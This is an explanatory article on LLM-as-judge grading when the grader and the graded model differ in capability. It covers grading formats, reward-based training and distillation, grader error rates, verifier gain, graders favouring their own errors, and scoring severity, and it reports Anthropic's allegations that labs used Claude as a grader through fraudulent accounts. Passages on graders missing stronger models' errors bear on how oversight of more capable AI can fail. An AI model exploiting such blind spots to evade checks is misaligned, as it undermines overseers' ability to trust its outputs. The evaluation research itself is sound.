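# When the Grader Is Far More Capable Than the Model It Grades

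## Graders, graded models and the gap between them

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often use one model to grade another. The grader, which many papers call a judge or a verifier, reads the graded model's output and returns a score, a ranking or a decision to accept or reject. The practice spread because older automatic measures worked poorly on open-ended text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that two of these measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference text, but a good answer may share few words with the reference. An LLM can assess helpfulness or logic more directly, and it costs less than human reviewers. The grader is often far more capable than the model it grades, and this difference in ability is the capability gap.

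Claude's developer, Anthropic, alleged one case in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, of holding more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. In some of them, Anthropic alleged, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric (a list of criteria) and so used it as a reward model, a model whose scores steer another model's training. Anthropic did not say how many of the exchanges were grading, and the total also includes requests for reasoning on various tasks and for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries. When the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations in September, China's foreign ministry called them unfounded, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*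 (2026).

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the open Olmo models, doubted that the grading amounted to much. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he wrote that 150,000 samples are a very small part of what training a model takes, and that access spread over so many accounts was very unlikely to have fed a live training run. His later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, suggested that the samples were for a small experiment or for starting off an internal model. Anthropic has since alleged more grading of this kind. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 12.1 million further exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, mostly connected with copying Claude's reasoning. It also accuses two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Xiaomi, of using Claude to judge answers.

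### Forms of grading

Li and colleagues write grading as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a grader J takes n candidate answers and returns a result R. With one candidate, the grading is pointwise, and the result might be a score of 7 out of 10. With two, it is pairwise, and the grader picks the better answer or declares a tie. With more, the grader can rank the whole list or select the best few.

These formats can give conflicting results. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a grader may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 when it sees them separately, yet fail to pick A when it sees both. In pairwise comparisons, a grader can also prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Research reviewed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that pairwise verdicts agree better with human judgments, because each answer gives the grader something to compare the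 other with, but that they are also more easily influenced by length and tone.

Pairwise grading also requires many more judgments than pointwise grading. Twenty answers need 20 pointwise scores, but comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons. Because graders are sensitive to the order of the two answers, a common precaution is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which raises the total to 380. Comparing every model with one fixed model, the anchor, takes fewer comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on a website where people vote between chatbots, describes a test of this design. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers to 350 prompts with those of the anchor, the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, in both orders, for 700 comparisons per model.

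Pointwise grading is still used because some applications need an absolute score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on grading mathematics, lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to pupils as examples.

A grader may receive a reference answer or a rubric along with the question and the answer. A reference lets the grader compare answers instead of solving the problem itself. The reference prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tells the grader to compare the answer with the reference, find and correct mistakes, and explain its evaluation before giving a rating from 1 to 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references for factual questions on which the grader's own knowledge may be unreliable. References can also make scores more stable and reduce bias toward long answers, according to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better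 Judges* (2025). A rubric specifies what earns credit. For an arithmetic problem, it might give one point for the right order of operations and one for the right total.

A grader can return a number, a verdict, a written critique, or a critique followed by a number. The form depends partly on the kind of grader. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes prompted LLMs, which take their criteria from a prompt and can explain their judgments, from reward models in the narrower sense, which get fixed criteria from their training data and usually return only a score. Under that distinction, the case Anthropic alleged involved a prompted grader, Claude, used as a reward model.

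### One answer, three uses

Suppose a model must work out 5 + 2 × 3 and writes, "5 + 2 is 7, and 7 × 3 is 21." The correct result is 11. This example shows how much a student (a graded model that trains on the grader's signal) can learn from such a mistake. It is close to one in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines on training small models.

On a benchmark, a grader given the reference answer 11 marks the response wrong. The mark goes into an average, perhaps 62% correct, which the developer reads. The mark isn't fed back to the model that wrote the response, so the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change.

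In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the grader's judgment becomes a reward. The student writes several answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, rescales each reward by subtracting the mean reward for all answers to the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four are wrong, every rescaled reward is zero and the student gets no signal from that prompt.

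*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this kind of training gives every token, or word fragment, in an answer the same credit. The −0.58 therefore applies equally to the correct step "7 × 3 is 21" and to the premature addition. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is, and a ten-point score carries at most about 3.3 bits. The training pushes the student away from the whole answer without indicating where the mistake is.

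DPO can train a student on pairwise verdicts without a separate reward. It takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the student as the baseline. If the grader prefers "2 × 3 is 6, and 5 + 6 is 11" to the answer above, DPO shifts probability towards the preferred answer. This gives the student a better answer to learn from, but the verdict still does not show which step was wrong.

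On-policy distillation is far more specific. The student writes the answer, and a teacher, a model whose token probabilities the student should come to match, scores every token of it. The score for a token, in the form that *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) gives, is

log p(token | teacher) − log p(token | student),

where both probabilities take the preceding tokens as given. It is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, transcribes the teacher's probabilities from an illustration of the sum: 40% for the opening "5", 80% for "+", and 5% for the "2" that follows. If the student had given that "2" a probability of 60%, its score would be ln(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. The penalty lands on the step where the answer went wrong.

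These scores, averaged over what the student writes and with the sign reversed, estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the student from the teacher. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when the two are identical. If the student splits its probability 80/20 between two tokens and the teacher splits it 50/50, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), about 0.19. The divergence of the teacher from the student is about 0.22, so papers have to state which direction they use. Thinking Machines uses the divergence of the student from the teacher, called "reverse KL".

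*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) distinguishes methods that compare student and teacher over complete answers from methods that compare them one token at a time and ignore what each token leads to later. Thinking Machines uses the second kind, in which token scores measure agreement with the teacher at each step rather than correctness. In one of its examples, a small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a much larger Qwen model that answers the question correctly, heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong turns but gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from what the student had already written.

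The more detailed feedback seems to help considerably. Thinking Machines quotes results from the developers of Qwen3 on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. A student that started at 55.0% reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation instead. However, distillation also uses a teacher that can already solve many such problems, so denser feedback is not the only difference between the two methods.

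Token-by-token scoring requires the teacher's probabilities, and Lambert notes that companies selling access to their models do not expose the information needed for distillation in this strict sense. Customers can still buy scores, verdicts and critiques. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a way to turn a critique into token scores. The grader writes a comment on the student's answer, and a separate teacher uses the comment to supply the probabilities. That teacher can be the student's own model with the comment added to its input. The grader then does not need to reveal any probabilities or share the student's vocabulary.

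### Measuring the grader and the gap

Accepting a wrong answer does different damage from rejecting a correct one, so a single accuracy figure for a grader leaves out too much. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. If it accepts 54 of 60 correct answers, its TPR is 90%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If it rejects 30 of 40 wrong answers, its TNR is 75%. A grader that accepted all 100 of these answers would still be 60% accurate, with a TPR of 100% and a TNR of zero, but it would be useless as a source of rewards.

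When a grader returns a score or a confidence, its calibration also matters. Calibration is how closely scores match the true quality of answers, or how closely confidences match the frequency of correct answers. If a well-calibrated grader gives each of 50 answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 40 of them are correct. A grader can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it adds two points to every score. This error doesn't affect the ranking, but it does harm when a fixed pass mark decides which answers enter a training set.

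Researchers mostly measure the capability gap in one of two ways. The simpler is to compare the two models' pass rates on the same tasks. If the grader solves 90 of 100 problems and the graded model solves 40, the gap is 50 points. This figure is easy to read but depends heavily on the choice of problems. Both models score near 100% when the problems are too easy and near zero when they are too hard, so the figure can hide a large difference in ability.

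The other measure, the Elo rating, comes from chess and rests on head-to-head results. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. Only the difference between the ratings matters. For a model 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the result 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09, so leaving draws aside it wins about 9% of the time. At 100 points behind it wins 36%, and at 800 points about 1%. A model that does better than the formula predicts moves up.

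Unlike pass rates, Elo ratings have no ceiling, but very large gaps are hard to measure because the stronger model wins nearly every contest. Distinguishing an 800-point lead from a 1,000-point lead requires thousands of comparisons, since the weaker model's win rate is 1% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. The formula also places all models on a single line, which fits poorly when a grader prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rating also depends on what decided the contests, so a 400-point lead in a strategy game may have little to do with a 400-point lead in votes on chatbot replies.

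That is one reason why a gap on one task need not hold on another, and training is a second. Thinking Machines points out that small models with strong training in a field often beat larger general ones there. Its experiment with an assistant for internal company documents is an extreme case, because a model that has never seen the documents can only guess at their contents, whatever its size. Even the strongest model has no lead on such questions over a small one trained on the documents, unless it is given a reference answer. Grading is also a different skill from solving. *RealMath-Eval* requires graders to give partial credit for a written solution, and a high pass rate on final answers does not guarantee that a model will notice a missing intermediate step. A gap in pass rate or Elo is therefore only indirect evidence about the quality of the grades.

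The first question about a stronger grader is whether its judgments are right, including on answers from a much weaker model. The second is what a student model learns from it. Scores and token probabilities can pass on ability, even during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. But they may also pass on style and unintended traits, and a teacher can be so far ahead that the student learns less from it (the "capacity gap"). The third question is what changes when the grader is the less capable party. People who oversee AI systems more capable than themselves would be in that position, and models may already be in it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave cybersecurity challenges to the top model of another American lab and used Claude Opus 4.6, by then no longer Anthropic's best model, mainly to grade the answers.

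## Which errors a stronger grader catches

A grader's TPR and TNR change with the problem and with the model that wrote the answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects by having 15 models grade one another. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion weights (the "8B" in Llama-3.1-8B means 8 billion), and the fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 math problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college-level knowledge, and 901 reasoning questions in plain language, such as whether a conclusion follows from a passage.

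Each model answered every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty was its average pass rate across all 15 models. For the grading, the researchers drew eight answers per model and problem, four right and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each. The grader saw the problem and the answer but no reference, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged the answer correct or incorrect.

Problem difficulty mainly affected the share of correct answers that graders accepted (the TPR). This share was higher for easier problems in all three subject areas, while the share of wrong answers that graders rejected (the TNR) showed no clear trend. The strength of the graded model mainly affected the TNR, and graders missed far more of the errors made by strong models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The TPR was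 mostly above 0.7 whichever model was graded, and slightly higher for strong models.

Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so problem difficulty could have explained the steep fall in TNR. To rule that out, Zhou and colleagues compared TNRs only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per model for each problem. The steep fall remained. It also remained with a larger grader, Qwen3-235B, with a different grading prompt, and with reasoning models as graders, which write long chains of thought before giving a verdict.

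The 68% and 17% come from an extreme pair. Qwen3-32B is better at mathematics than Qwen2.5-72B, so the 17% comes from a grader that is weaker than the model it grades. Both models are also from Alibaba, and graders are more lenient towards models that resemble them. But for nearly every grader, the TNR fell as the graded model got stronger. A developer who wants to correct an average score for a grader's errors therefore cannot measure the error rates on one model and assume they hold for another.

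### Why a weak model's mistakes show

One problem asks for the chance that two people, each picking at random from the first six primes, get an even sum. The sum is even if both pick 2 (1 chance in 36) or both pick odd primes (25 in 36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that a 2 with an odd prime gives an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this answer, pointed to the contradiction, and worked out 13/18 itself.

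GPT-4o made a different mistake on the same problem. It overlooked the case in which both people pick 2, then reasoned consistently to an answer of 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the answer and repeated in its explanation that both numbers must be odd. The grader clearly could solve the problem, because it had done so when grading Llama's answer, but it didn't do so when the argument it was grading had no visible flaw.

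To see whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, meaning self-contradictions, elementary slips in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the model, the less often its wrong answers contained such errors. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. GPT-4.1-mini may overlook more errors in polished answers, and the researchers didn't correct the surface errors in weak answers to see whether graders would then accept them.

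A similar pattern appears with a newer model in *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations. All three graders tested had the most trouble with false citations written by GPT-5.1, catching between 66% and 73% of them. The same graders caught at least 92% of the citations designed to fool them. The benchmark did not vary the strength of the model writing the citations, so it can't show that a weaker model's false citations are easier to catch.

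Graders often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they also reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each colour, with the same five colours in both bags. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to match again. When Bob picks, his bag holds six balls, two of them in the colour Alice moved, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right, but GPT-4o, as the grader, got 1/5 and rejected the answer.

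As problems get harder, more of a grader's false rejections involve a mistake in its own solution. Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts on correct answers at each level of difficulty and used GPT-4.1-mini to look for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. On the hard set, 39.1% of the false rejections contained one, so these mistakes explain many of the false rejections but not most.

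A grader can even do worse than chance by comparing its own answer with the model's. If a question has three options and the grader always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is zero. It accepts a wrong answer only when that answer matches its own, which happens about half the time, so its TNR is about 0.5. Balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR, is then about 0.25, whereas a coin flip would score 0.5. The graders' balanced accuracy fell below 0.5 on the hardest plain-language reasoning problems, some of which have only three options. It did not fall below 0.5 on the knowledge questions, which have up to ten options, because two models rarely pick the same wrong option out of nine.

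### Where extra strength stops helping

Averaged over all problems, graders that solved more problems also graded better, and the relation was nearly linear, but it varied with difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the correlation between solving and grading was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, with pass rates of 10% to 30%, balanced accuracy rose with solving ability at first and then levelled off at around 0.65. In the other two subject areas, it hardly rose.

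Two graders show the plateau on mathematics problems with an average pass rate of 20% to 30%. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of these problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both graded with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a grader has to solve a large enough share of the problems before its grading improves, and that none of their models did. If so, the plateau reflects the limits of those models more than a limit of grading itself. The problems were hard for models from 2024 and 2025. A current frontier model would solve many more of them, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would grade them.

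On the easiest problems, differences in solving ability no longer explain differences in grading accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the mathematics problems that had pass rates above 90%, but their balanced accuracy still differed by about 0.1. Graders differ there in other ways, such as whether they notice a subtle error in a well-written solution, as in the example with the primes.

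### Verifier gain

Balanced accuracy describes the grader alone. A developer who uses a grader as a filter, keeping only the answers it accepts, needs to know how much better the accepted answers are than the full set. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference the verifier gain:

gain = precision − a,

where a is the graded model's accuracy and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision follows from the grader's two rates:

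precision = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)).

A grader's TNR can depend heavily on the model it grades. Qwen2.5-72B's was measured at 0.68 for one model and 0.17 for another. Suppose a weak model is 30% accurate and the grader has a TPR of 0.90 (both figures are invented) and a TNR of 0.68 on its answers. Of 100 answers, 30 are correct, and the grader accepts 27 of them. It also accepts 32% of the 70 wrong answers, or 22.4. The precision is 27/49.4, or about 55%, a gain of about 25 points over the model's accuracy.

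Now suppose a strong model is 70% accurate, and the grader has a TPR of 0.98 and a TNR of 0.17. Of every 100 answers, the grader accepts 68.6 of the 70 correct ones and 24.9 of the 30 wrong ones. The precision is 68.6/93.5, or about 73%, which is only about 3 points above the model's 70% accuracy.

Only a small part of the difference in gains comes from the strong model having less room to improve. If the grader had caught 68% of the strong model's errors too, the strong model's gain would have been almost 18 points. If it had caught only 17% of the weak model's errors, the weak model's gain would have shrunk to less than 2 points. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/(1 − TNR), which is 2.8 for the weak model and 1.2 for the strong one. Even after filtering, the weak model's answers are less accurate, at 55%, than the strong model's unfiltered ones.

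Verifier gain is the improvement a developer would get by sampling answers until the grader accepts one, with no limit on the number of tries. Lu and colleagues compared it with the improvement from actual resampling for 144 pairs of models. It predicted that improvement better when resampling was limited to ten tries than when it was limited to three.

Zhou and colleagues measured the same kind of gain, problem by problem, with GPT-4o as the filter. The gain was largest for weak to medium models, which make errors that GPT-4o catches but also produce enough correct answers to keep. In their most striking case, a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across all the problems in a subject area, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

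They also compared GPT-4o with a much smaller filter, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and whenever the graded model was strong. Neither grader added much in these cases, usually 10 points or less, so the narrower gap is little reason to use the smaller one. On easy problems, a model that is already 95% accurate can't gain more than 5 points. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o was only slightly better at grading than Qwen2.5-7B, and when the graded model was strong, both graders missed most of its errors.

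### When the grader resembles the graded model

Lu and colleagues asked whether it matters how closely a grader is related to the model it grades. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and competition mathematics to general knowledge. Their main grading results come from 21 of these models, all of which had further training after pretraining. Each graded its own answers, those of other models in its family (such as larger and smaller versions of Qwen3), and those of models from other families.

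Gains were smallest when models graded themselves and largest when they graded models from other families. Better solvers were no better at improving their own answers by grading them. They more readily accepted wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but were slightly stricter with other families.

This may be partly because some models already check their work while they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already looked for its own mistakes has fewer left to find when it checks again.

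Similarity between the grader and the model it grades also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues represented the content of each model's solutions as numerical vectors and measured how close two models' vectors were. The closer they were, the more wrong answers the grader accepted and, across model families, the smaller the gain.

This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of grading a model from the same family from the effect of the capability gap. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were among the best solvers in the study, so when they graded other families they were mostly grading weaker models, whose errors are easier to catch. The families also overlap, because the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models trained further on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model.

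*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a separate effect of kinship. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then graded wrong answers from all six without being told who wrote them. The analysis adjusted for some graders being more lenient overall and for some models' errors being easier to accept. All six still favoured their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. At the smallest ratio, a grader that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would accept about 78% of its own.

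Having the models solve the problem again did little to help. They gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time, even without seeing the original wrong answer. It helped more to have the model pick out one visual detail that would decide between two answers, and then check only that detail. This check caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12% of the rightly accepted ones.

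Using several graders helps only if their mistakes differ. *HALLMARK* found that graders with a similar tendency to raise false alarms made correlated mistakes, so another grader of the same kind added little independent evidence. These results suggest that a developer grading a small model would catch more errors with a grader from another model family than with an equally capable, larger model from the same family.

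The kind of task matters too. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic puzzles, and small gains on knowledge questions. A completed Sudoku is easy to check row by row, even if filling it in was hard, but a grader needs the same knowledge to check the year of a treaty as to state it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) qualifies this with experiments on synthetic facts, in which models could check facts better than they could produce them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

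### Does being good at solving make a model good at judging?

Developers often pick the best problem solver available as their grader. Two studies seem to disagree about whether that is sensible.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong, so that the grader could not rely on differences in style between models. Each grader saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and was counted as correct only if its two verdicts together favoured the right answer. A grader that guessed at random each time and never declared a tie would be counted as correct on a quarter of the pairs.

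The researchers then had four of the graders solve the same questions. Overall, solving and judging accuracy were close:

| Model | Solving | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

These averages combine very different results across subjects. All four models were better at judging mathematics answers than at solving the questions. GPT-4o, for example, solved 59% of the mathematics questions and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. The pattern was reversed in coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. These scores are long out of date. By early 2025, the reasoning model o3-mini had judged 81% of all pairs correctly, including every coding pair.

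Judging accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. When the researchers built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge dropped from 64% to 45%. The pairs come from questions that the model that wrote them gets right only some of the time, so they are bound to be hard for that model to judge.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models mark single answers as correct or incorrect. The answers came from three generally weaker models on 21 tasks. They too found that better solvers were better judges when they compared the graders with one another. But they found a much weaker link when they tested, question by question, whether each grader was more likely to judge an answer correctly if it could solve the question itself.

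The correctness of the answer complicates this comparison. All 11 graders accepted too much, and the share of answers they accepted exceeded the share that was actually correct by 11 to 22 points on average. A grader that accepts nearly everything will be right about nearly every correct answer, whether or not it could have solved the question. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third variable:

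r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)).

Graders that solved a question were only weakly to moderately more likely to judge an answer to it correctly, after controlling for whether that answer was correct. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of grader and dataset, and never above 0.5.

The two findings are compatible because the table from Tan and colleagues compares models, while the partial correlations compare questions within a single model. For example, two hypothetical graders might both judge 80% of answers correctly on questions they can solve and 60% on questions they can't. If the first solves 80% of the questions and the second solves 40%, they judge 76% and 68% of answers correctly overall. The better solver is the better judge, even though the correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it correctly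 is only about 0.2 within each grader.

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found in one experiment that models that solved more problems judged better on average, but individual models still picked the wrong answer in 15% to 35% of the answer pairs for questions they could solve. Qwen2.5-72B made the same kind of mistake when it accepted GPT-4o's answer about the primes.

The prompts differed too. Tan and colleagues told the grader to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. When the prompt asked only for a preference, GPT-4o's score fell from 57% to 51%. Lin and colleagues at first asked only for step-by-step reasoning. When they gave each grader its own earlier answer as a reference, the partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were then above 0.5.

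A higher correlation does not necessarily mean better grading, though. A grader that accepts only answers matching its own will be right whenever it has solved the question, but will reject every correct answer when it has not. Its grading therefore depends heavily on its ability to solve the questions. On a set of college-level knowledge questions, using their own answers as references improved grading only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions.

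Sun and colleagues gave graders the true answer. Both weak and strong graders then judged about 95% of pairs correctly, which suggests that most of their errors came from not having the right answer. They also trained a small grader, Qwen2.5-7B, to solve each question before judging, and rewarded it for both the solution and the verdict. Its average judging accuracy rose from 67% to about 73%.

A grader far more capable than the student model it grades can usually solve the problem correctly, so it should benefit from writing its own solution before grading. The risk is with problems the grader gets wrong. A weak student rarely solves these either, and when it does, the grader is likely to reject the answer. If the grader also rejects the student's other answers to that prompt, GRPO gives the student no signal from the correct one.

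## How the gap distorts scores and comparisons

Developers usually average many verdicts rather than act on a single one. They use the averages to compare models or to report how good one model is, and they use the grader's confidence to decide which verdicts a person should check. Comparing models only requires the grader to rank them correctly. Reporting a score also requires the score itself to be accurate, and deciding what to check requires the grader's confidence to match how often it is right. A grader can rank models correctly even when its scores and its confidence are both wrong.

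Suppose three small models each answer 100 questions and get 20, 30 and 40 right. A grader with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70% accepts 42, 48 and 54 of their answers. The ranking is correct, but every score is too high, and the differences between neighbouring models have shrunk from 10 points to 6. If the grader also reports 95% confidence in every verdict, it is overconfident, because only 76% of its 300 verdicts are right. Real graders reject a smaller share of a strong model's errors than of a weak model's, which distorts the scores further but tends not to change the ranking.

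*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) also found, on an easy task, that a grader can rank models well but get their scores wrong. Eleven LLMs and two text-matching rules marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, with reference answers supplied. Even the LLMs that agreed best with human markers gave some models scores up to 5 points off. One text-matching rule only checked whether a reference answer appeared anywhere in the response. It agreed with humans on individual answers much less often than these LLMs did, yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Most graders had more trouble ordering the weaker models than the stronger ones.

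### Severity and leniency

Newer graders also differ widely in how they use a scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares human scores with those of 12 LLMs on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. Each LLM's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the graders were nearly interchangeable by that measure. But on average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the humans did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. A constant offset like this can change the pass rate without affecting the correlation. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite.

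A grader's capability doesn't seem to explain its severity. Nova Lite, a cheap model, was about as severe as the far more expensive Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much milder than either. On a second collection of essays, written in English, all 11 graders that Sunkavalli could still use were harsher than the trained human raters, but they ranked differently by severity, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most severe. Rewording the English rubric changed the ranking again.

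When a strong grader scores a weak model, it matters more whether the grader's severity depends on the quality of the work. It seemed to on the Brazilian essays, where the graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Much of this could be a statistical artefact. Human scores contain chance errors, so the essays with the lowest scores include some that were underrated, and almost any other grader would score those higher.

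Sunkavalli tested for this on the English essays, which had each been scored by two people. Sunkavalli used one person's scores to sort the essays by quality and the other's as the standard for the LLMs. On two of the four sets of essays, all 11 graders still favoured weaker essays over stronger ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, showed the reverse. Strong graders may therefore score weak work too generously on some tasks and too harshly on others.

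Another way to look for an effect of the gap is to grade the same work with a newer version of the grader, which is usually more capable. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. Three of the newer models were harsher than their predecessors and two were more lenient. The largest shifts were 133 points harsher, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and 125 points more lenient, from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite.

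Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found no consistent direction in how scores changed between versions either. They had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, but the difference was much smaller, and possibly zero, on a broader set. Both newer versions separated the clean proposals from the flawed ones better than the older versions did, so they had improved as graders even though their scores had shifted in opposite directions.

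An average score would hide what went wrong in the third upgrade, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It could still tell the proposals apart. It wrote a specific justification for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones. It failed when it had to turn that assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model's scores for code reviews did not collapse in this way.

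A newer grader might score differently because it knows more. To check this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal. The facts narrowed the difference between versions by less than 0.15 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts had a similar effect.

People wrote the essays, and the proposals came from conference submissions, so neither study shows how a grader's severity changes as the capability gap between it and a weak model widens. Their results are still evidence against the common assumption that more capable graders are harsher.

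### What strong models find difficult

A strong model may also misjudge how hard a task is for a weaker one. This matters when the strong model gives the weaker one partial credit, decides what counts as a good attempt, or picks its training problems. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on questions from four exams: the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), a Cambridge test of English reading, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Each exam supplied 667 to 1,385 questions, and trials with real students had measured each question's difficulty. More than 300 medical students had tried each USMLE question.

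In one part of the study, the models saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how difficult students would find it. Their estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulties (1 would mean identical order). More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5 scored 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. The models also generally underestimated the difficulty, and the stronger ones agreed with one another more than with the student data.

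In the other part, the models took the exams themselves. Li and colleagues looked at the third of questions that students found hardest and calculated the share that more than 90% of the models (at least 19 of 21) solved. They call this share the savant rate. It was 70.4% on the USMLE and between 22% and 32% on the other three exams. A model's own success on the medical questions is therefore a poor guide to which ones students find hard.

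The researchers also estimated each question's difficulty for the models with a formula from test theory,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

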